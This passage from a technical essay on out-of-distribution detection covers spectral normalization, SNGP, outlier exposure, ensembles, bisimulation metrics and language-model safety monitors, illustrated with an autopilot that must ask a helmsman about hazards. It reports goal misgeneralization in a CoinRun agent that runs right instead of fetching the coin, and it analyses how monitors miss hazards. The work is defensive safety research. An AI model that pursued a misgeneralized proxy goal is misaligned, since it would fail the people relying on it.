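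Practical networks don't meet the conditions of this result. It requires the representation to have as many entries as the input, while image networks compress their input. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most work allows a factor above 1 because that performs better, but the lower bound then disappears. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP doesn't constrain batch normalization, a step that rescales signals inside the network and can stretch them by a factor of up to about 12. Their method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), constrains this step too.

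The second half of SNGP is an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the training representations. For an exact Gaussian process with one noise-free training example *x*′ and a starting variance of 1, the variance at *x* is

1 − exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²)

This is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues tested the two halves separately. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on small photographs in ten classes and for a language network trained on requests to 150 services. The language network had to detect requests that none of the services could handle.

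| Network | Photographs vs house numbers | Photographs vs 100 other classes | Requests vs out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.964 |

The output layer produced the whole improvement on photographs, but both it and spectral normalization helped on language. The ordinary image networks already had residual connections, which may have prevented most of the collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported a rise from 0.498 to 0.959, but they were comparing against a network without residual connections.

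*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network. However, SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that this approximation becomes more certain everywhere as data accumulate. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP was very uncertain in a region without data after 1,000 training points, but after a million it was as certain there as in regions with data. An agent using SNGP would thus become more prone to false familiarity the longer it learned. DUE avoids this by comparing inputs with a small set of representative points.

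*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) varied how strongly these methods were made to preserve distances. Stronger enforcement was not associated with better OOD detection or with uncertainty that better ranked right predictions above wrong ones, which suggests that preserving distances is not what makes the methods work. Stronger enforcement clearly helped only in a method that instead trains the network to reconstruct its input from its representation.

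They also measured how well several methods separated right predictions from wrong ones as conditions gradually changed. One method, DDU, combines spectral normalization with a score much like the Mahalanobis distance, so it resembles a familiarity check on a distance-preserving network. In a driving simulator with fading daylight and increasing rain, its AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.854 for ordinary softmax uncertainty and 0.853 for SNGP. This tests error detection, not novelty detection, so DDU may have responded correctly to the changed light. But a mentor who took over whenever DDU signalled novelty would often have stepped in when the network was right and missed cases where it was wrong.

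### Why pixel distance isn't risk distance

The bound preserves whatever distance *d* measures. Liu, Padhy and colleagues ask for a "suitable" distance that reflects meaningful differences, such as how far apart two sentences are in meaning. But spectral normalization controls straight-line distance, which for images is the distance between pixel values. Postels and colleagues suspect that this explains their results, because pixel distance means little for images.

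Suppose a picture of an empty lake has 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Adding a dinghy changes 25 pixels by 0.4 each, which moves the picture by √(25 · 0.4²) = 2. A slight brightening of the sky and water changes all 10,000 pixels by 0.05 and moves the picture by √(10,000 · 0.05²) = 5. A network that preserved these distances exactly would place the picture with the dinghy closer to the original than the brighter picture of the empty lake, so any distance threshold that accepts the change of light would also accept the dinghy.

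If the designer set the threshold below 2, the guarantee would hold for this pair, but the autopilot would call the helmsman every time the light changed. Preserving pixel distance therefore reduces false familiarity only if the designer accepts a lot of false novelty. It keeps the network from discarding the hazard entirely, but gives the hazard no more weight than a cloud of the same contrast.

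Even this protection may not cover small hazards. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* proves that, under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. These coarse differences survive when the network shrinks the picture. The result doesn't guarantee the same for fine detail, and a distant dinghy adds only fine detail to the picture.

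### Correcting features and borrowing better ones

A designer can try to remove the shortcut instead of preserving everything, but it helps to know first whether the network has one. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, looked for groups of neurons that tend to be active together, which may indicate an unusually direct path from input to output. They trained 70 networks on ordinary pictures and 70 on each of six versions with planted shortcuts. The structure of these groups differed significantly between the networks trained on ordinary pictures and those trained on each altered version. A designer could use the test to reject a network before deployment, but it gives one result for the whole network, so an agent can't use it to decide when to ask.

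If the designer knows which feature is misleading, training can compensate for it. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a method that needs only a stand-in for the background, such as the pixels outside a central square. In a version of Waterbirds where 90% of the training birds had a matching background and 90% of the test birds had the wrong one, the method reached 83% accuracy. A model trained on data without the correlation between bird and background reached 90%.

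This measures classification, not novelty detection, but Zhang and Ranganath found that similar training also improved detection. In principle it reduces both errors, because the network gives less weight to an unusual background and more to an unusual object. The training can cause misses if the stand-in for the background is badly chosen. Boats often enter the picture from the side, so a network that has learned to ignore the border may miss a boat until it reaches the middle.

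Pretraining on broad data doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) introduced Maximum Concept Matching, a detector that uses a network trained on pictures and captions from many sources. Its highest reported miss rate on Waterbirds is 25.66%, far below the roughly 74% that Ming and colleagues found for the energy score, although the networks and training conditions differed.

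Keeping a pretrained encoder frozen and separate from the policy also avoids the damage that Zohrabi and colleagues saw after further training. In the toy example from the theory section, the policy receives only the background *b* and always proposes to proceed. If the familiarity check uses a separate encoder that also retains the hazard, the nearest state to (b, 1) where the mentor proceeded is (b, 0), at distance 1. With a threshold below 1, the agent asks and stops safely.

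The agent will also ask at every later hazard, because its policy never learns. With one hazard per thousand steps, it will ask about ten questions in 10,000 steps, whereas without asking it would have a 0.1% chance of surviving that long. This is the best theoretical argument for a separate monitor. The policy can rely on a shortcut indefinitely, as long as the monitor doesn't rely on the same one.

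Li and colleagues tested twelve models of increasing size, up to the largest version of DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. Even with the largest DINOv2's representation, their linear oracle had an error (one minus AUROC) above 5% when it separated ImageNet pictures from those in ImageNet-OOD. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle, and choosing the right directions in the representation recovered much of the difference.

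Scale therefore seems to slowly reduce the share of unfamiliar pictures that look identical to the network, but it does not solve the problem of weighting.

A separate monitor could also model the familiar data directly and flag inputs to which it assigns a low probability. Li and colleagues show why a better model of the familiar data needn't be a better detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0, and OOD inputs follow one around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks them by how far right they lie and reaches 0.92. It scores higher because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right, which can't be learned from the familiar data alone.

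### Showing the network what to fear

Outlier exposure gives the network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. The usual loss gains a second term:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + α · CE(f(x′), uniform)

CE stands for cross-entropy, *x* is a familiar input with label *y*, and *x*′ is an outlier, for which the network should give every class the same probability. The weight α sets how much the outliers count. Liu, Padhy and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are the best prediction in the worst case when nothing is known about an unfamiliar input. If a network learned this response for all unfamiliar inputs, its softmax uncertainty would be a good reason to ask for help.

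Li and colleagues tested whether the response carries over to inputs unlike the outliers. They trained a network on ten classes of small photographs, using pictures from other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from photographs. The training also made the network over ten percentage points less accurate on familiar objects under changed conditions. If a detector treats such objects as unfamiliar, it calls the mentor unnecessarily, so outlier exposure can add false alarms while reducing missed detections.

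Adding an explicit "unknown" class led to a similar result. The network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It then assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class, but often didn't assign hamsters and mice to it, because they look more like porcupines than like cups. An autopilot trained with buoys as the unknown might therefore recognize a small boat as unfamiliar but miss a swimmer.

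*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) describes a way to create outliers from the training pictures, so no separate collection is necessary. The method's tests include Waterbirds scenes without the bird. Training pictures contain the material for such outliers because they all have backgrounds, but they can't supply a boat if none of them shows one.

### Ensembles and the limits of uncertainty

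An ensemble, which needs no outliers, consists of several networks that learn the same task from different starting points. The agent asks for help when their average prediction is uncertain. On small photographs with added noise and blur, Postels and colleagues found that an ensemble separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.782 for a single network. Ensembles can thus reduce false familiarity for inputs on which the members differ, but the earlier tests on two-part images showed that they don't help if every member relies on the same shortcut.

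Li and colleagues raise a more general objection. An ensemble or a Bayesian network represents uncertainty about which parameters are right. Additional familiar data reduces that uncertainty, and unlimited data would eliminate it, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. The researchers trained a Bayesian last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its OOD detection worsened as the training set grew.

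The objection is right about the experiment but too sweeping as a general argument, because familiar data can't settle every parameter. In the Bayesian layer that SNGP uses, the precision of a single weight, meaning one divided by its variance, is roughly

τ + Σ p(1 − p) · φ²

Here τ is the starting precision, φ is the feature's value in a training example, and *p* is the predicted probability of one of two classes. The sum runs over all training examples, and the formula leaves out overlap with other features. If the feature responds only to boats and the training data contain none, φ is always 0 and the precision stays at τ, so the network remains uncertain about a boat no matter how many ducks it is trained on.

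But a real feature is rarely exactly zero. Suppose φ fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and p(1 − p) averages 0.1. With τ = 1, a million training examples raise the precision from 1 to 41. The network has then learned to ignore the fluctuations, and it will ignore a boat with almost as much confidence. Parameter uncertainty is therefore most useful when the representation has a separate direction for the hazard, which a good distance also requires.

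### Models that fit the data in different ways

Ordinary ensemble members may all learn the same shortcut because nothing in their training prevents it. Diversification methods reward them for relying on different features. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, DivDis, which trains a single network with several outputs, or heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled dataset towards statistical independence. A related method, D-BAT, trains models one after another to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the unlabelled data.

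The penalty in DivDis is mutual information, which is 0 when the two heads' predictions are independent. With two equally common classes, its maximum is 1 bit, when the heads always agree. Suppose one head recognizes birds and the other recognizes backgrounds. If all combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures, the mutual information is 0. But if 95% of the birds have a matching background, it is 0.71 bits. A head that contradicted the first one on a random half of the pictures would have a lower penalty without learning anything about birds. The unlabelled data therefore have to contain enough birds on mismatched backgrounds for the useful disagreement to have a low penalty.

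A familiarity check can use disagreement between the heads as its novelty score, which can help with unseen hazards. If the training data contain no boats, "always hold course" and "hold course unless there is a boat" fit them equally well. A set of models that included both rules would disagree at the first boat, and the agent would ask. But "hold course unless the light is orange" fits the data too. If the set includes every rule consistent with the data, the agent asks about every change, which eliminates false familiarity but produces constant false novelty. The training method therefore has to favour rules about boats over rules about light, a preference it can't learn from the labelled data.

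Armstrong and colleagues applied a method of this family to the CoinRun agent that runs right. They call it concept extrapolation, which means extending learned concepts to new situations. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level. From these images and the original training data, the algorithm produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right end and getting the coin.

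One version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For another version, a person saw one typical image for each goal and chose the right goal, which is a single bit of information. That agent then trained further on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple rule that moves right and jumps at random.

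| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The agent with the chosen goal also turned back for coins it had passed, so it wasn't merely better at avoiding monsters. The result supports the idea that a network can recover the neglected feature if it is trained to find a second explanation of the same data. It also suggests that it is sensible to have a mentor answer one well-chosen question, as happened here, instead of thousands.

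These figures need an independent check. The algorithm is proprietary, most of the researchers' evidence is a single percentage per agent, and they don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The paper's title claims to solve goal misgeneralization, but the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Without an agent trained on random coin positions for comparison, it is hard to tell how many of those levels were too difficult.

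The larger obstacle for safety is getting unlabelled data that includes the hazard. The new levels all had randomly placed coins, so 50 of them were enough to distinguish the two goals. If one scene in a thousand contained a boat, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding one in 50 scenes. The agent also gathered its images by acting in the new levels, where mistakes did no harm.

### Measuring distance by consequences

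All the remedies so far start from what a situation looks like. Behavioural distances start from what happens in it. The best known is the bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if every action leads to similar rewards now and similar states afterwards. The version below uses safety as the reward. As before, safe(s, a) is the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in state *s*, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states:

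d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( |safe(s, a) − safe(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) )

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later consequences less weight. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving probability between states. The transport distance *W* is the lowest possible average of d(u, v), where each move from state *u* to state *v* is weighted by the probability moved.

The definition is circular because *d* appears inside *W*, but *d* can be computed by iteration, starting with a distance of 0 between all states. Each round computes the right-hand side for every pair and uses the results as the new distances. This multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution. If two states have the same safety and the same next-state probabilities for every action, both terms are 0 in every round, so their distance is 0 however different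 they look.

The example has three scenes: a duck in daylight, a duck in orange light and a dinghy in daylight. Turning is always safe. Holding course is always safe in the duck scenes, but safe with probability 0.5 in the dinghy scene. All scenes lead to the same open water unless there is a collision, which ends the run and is already covered by the safety term. The distance between the two duck scenes is therefore 0, and the dinghy scene is 0.5 from each. By pixel distance, the change in light was larger than the change from duck to dinghy.

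The metric also accounts for future outcomes. In two calm stretches of water, holding course leads to the duck in one and to the dinghy in the other, while turning leads to open water in both. Nothing dangerous has happened yet, so the safety term is 0. With γ = 0.9, the transport term, and therefore the distance, is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. One step earlier, the distance would be 0.405.

This suits the safety guarantee almost exactly. The maximum covers every action, so for each one

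|safe(s, a) − safe(s′, a)| ≤ d(s, s′)

That is Lipschitz continuity with a constant of 1. By the argument in the theory section, local generalization then holds with L = 2 if the mentor always picks the safest action. The 2025 proof fits less closely because it also limits differences in the next-state probabilities themselves, whereas the transport distance ignores differences between next states that are equally safe. So in principle the metric reduces both errors, by separating states with different risks and ignoring differences that have no consequences.

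To use the metric on pictures, a designer would train an encoder so that distances between representations match it. For two observed states with the same action *a*, the training target would be

‖h(s) − h(s′)‖ ≈ |reward difference| + γ · W(predicted next representations)

The agent never observes safe(s, a), and its data may contain no catastrophe. If it contains none, every recorded step has the same safety reward. In the first round of the calculation, all reward differences are 0, and the transport term is 0 because all states start at distance 0 from each other. Later rounds change nothing, so the learned metric is 0 everywhere. The encoder may then map all situations to one point, which is complete feature collapse, and the agent would find everything familiar.

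Observing hazards that the mentor handles well is also not enough. A common simplification drops the maximum over actions and compares states only under the actions somebody took. The helmsman holds course for the duck and turns for the dinghy, and both scenes end safely in open water, so the distance between them under his actions is 0. That distance leaves out what would happen if he held course for the dinghy, and the asthma records had the same gap for actions nobody took.

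One could instead use the mentor's choices in place of the missing rewards, much like the embedding from the theory section that represents each state by the mentor's action. The duck and the dinghy are then far apart without anyone having to witness a collision. But for a kind of boat the mentor has never met, the distance depends on what the encoder learned from other cases, which may again be a shortcut.

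A simulator could supply collisions, which would provide the differences between actions that recordings lack. If the simulator models boats realistically, the metric can learn that boats matter without anyone labelling them as hazards. But it can learn this only about objects that the simulator includes.

### Asking whether the scene is dangerous

A monitor built on a language model can draw on the great deal that people have written about accidents a given robot will never experience. This gives it an advantage over any distance learned from the robot's own safe history. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a monitor for scenes that combine ordinary objects in unusual ways, such as a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A vision model turns the camera image into a list of objects, and a language model then assesses from the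 list whether the scene could mislead the robot.

A language model monitor addresses the problem more directly because it assesses how dangerous a scene is rather than how familiar it looks. A novelty detector may rightly accept a duck with a dinghy behind it, since nothing in the scene is new, but a language model can infer that a ship should not hold course. The monitor also doesn't learn from the robot's task, so shortcuts in that task can't damage it.

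The monitor can still miss hazards. If the vision model lists only "lake" and "ducks", the language model can't take the dinghy into account. A model that takes the picture directly doesn't need the list, but the background also affected the answers that the multimodal models in *SpurLens* gave about birds. If the monitor and the familiarity check both respond to water, they will tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose the check misses 70% of dinghies and the monitor misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both fail on 7% of dinghies, but if the monitor misses only dinghies that the check also misses, both fail on 10%.

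A large model, like the remote assistants in the Cruise case, might have been too slow to prevent the impact but could still have advised the car once it had stopped.

A monitor needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate. For example, a monitor might assess a scene every second, miss 10% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless scenes. If one scene in a thousand is hazardous, then over 100,000 scenes it would catch 90 of the 100 hazards but also raise 4,995 false alarms, about three a minute. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, and a helmsman would soon stop taking them seriously. Requiring several detections in a row before sounding an alarm would reduce the number of alarms but delay the real ones.

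The ten missed hazards are the more serious problem, since ten left the agent in the toy example almost no chance of survival. A fixed miss rate can't provide the guarantee by itself, because the number of misses grows with the length of the voyage. The outlook is better if the autopilot learns from the hazards the monitor detects. The helmsman answers each alarm, and if the policy can represent boats, a few answers might teach it to turn for the next boat even if the monitor misses it.
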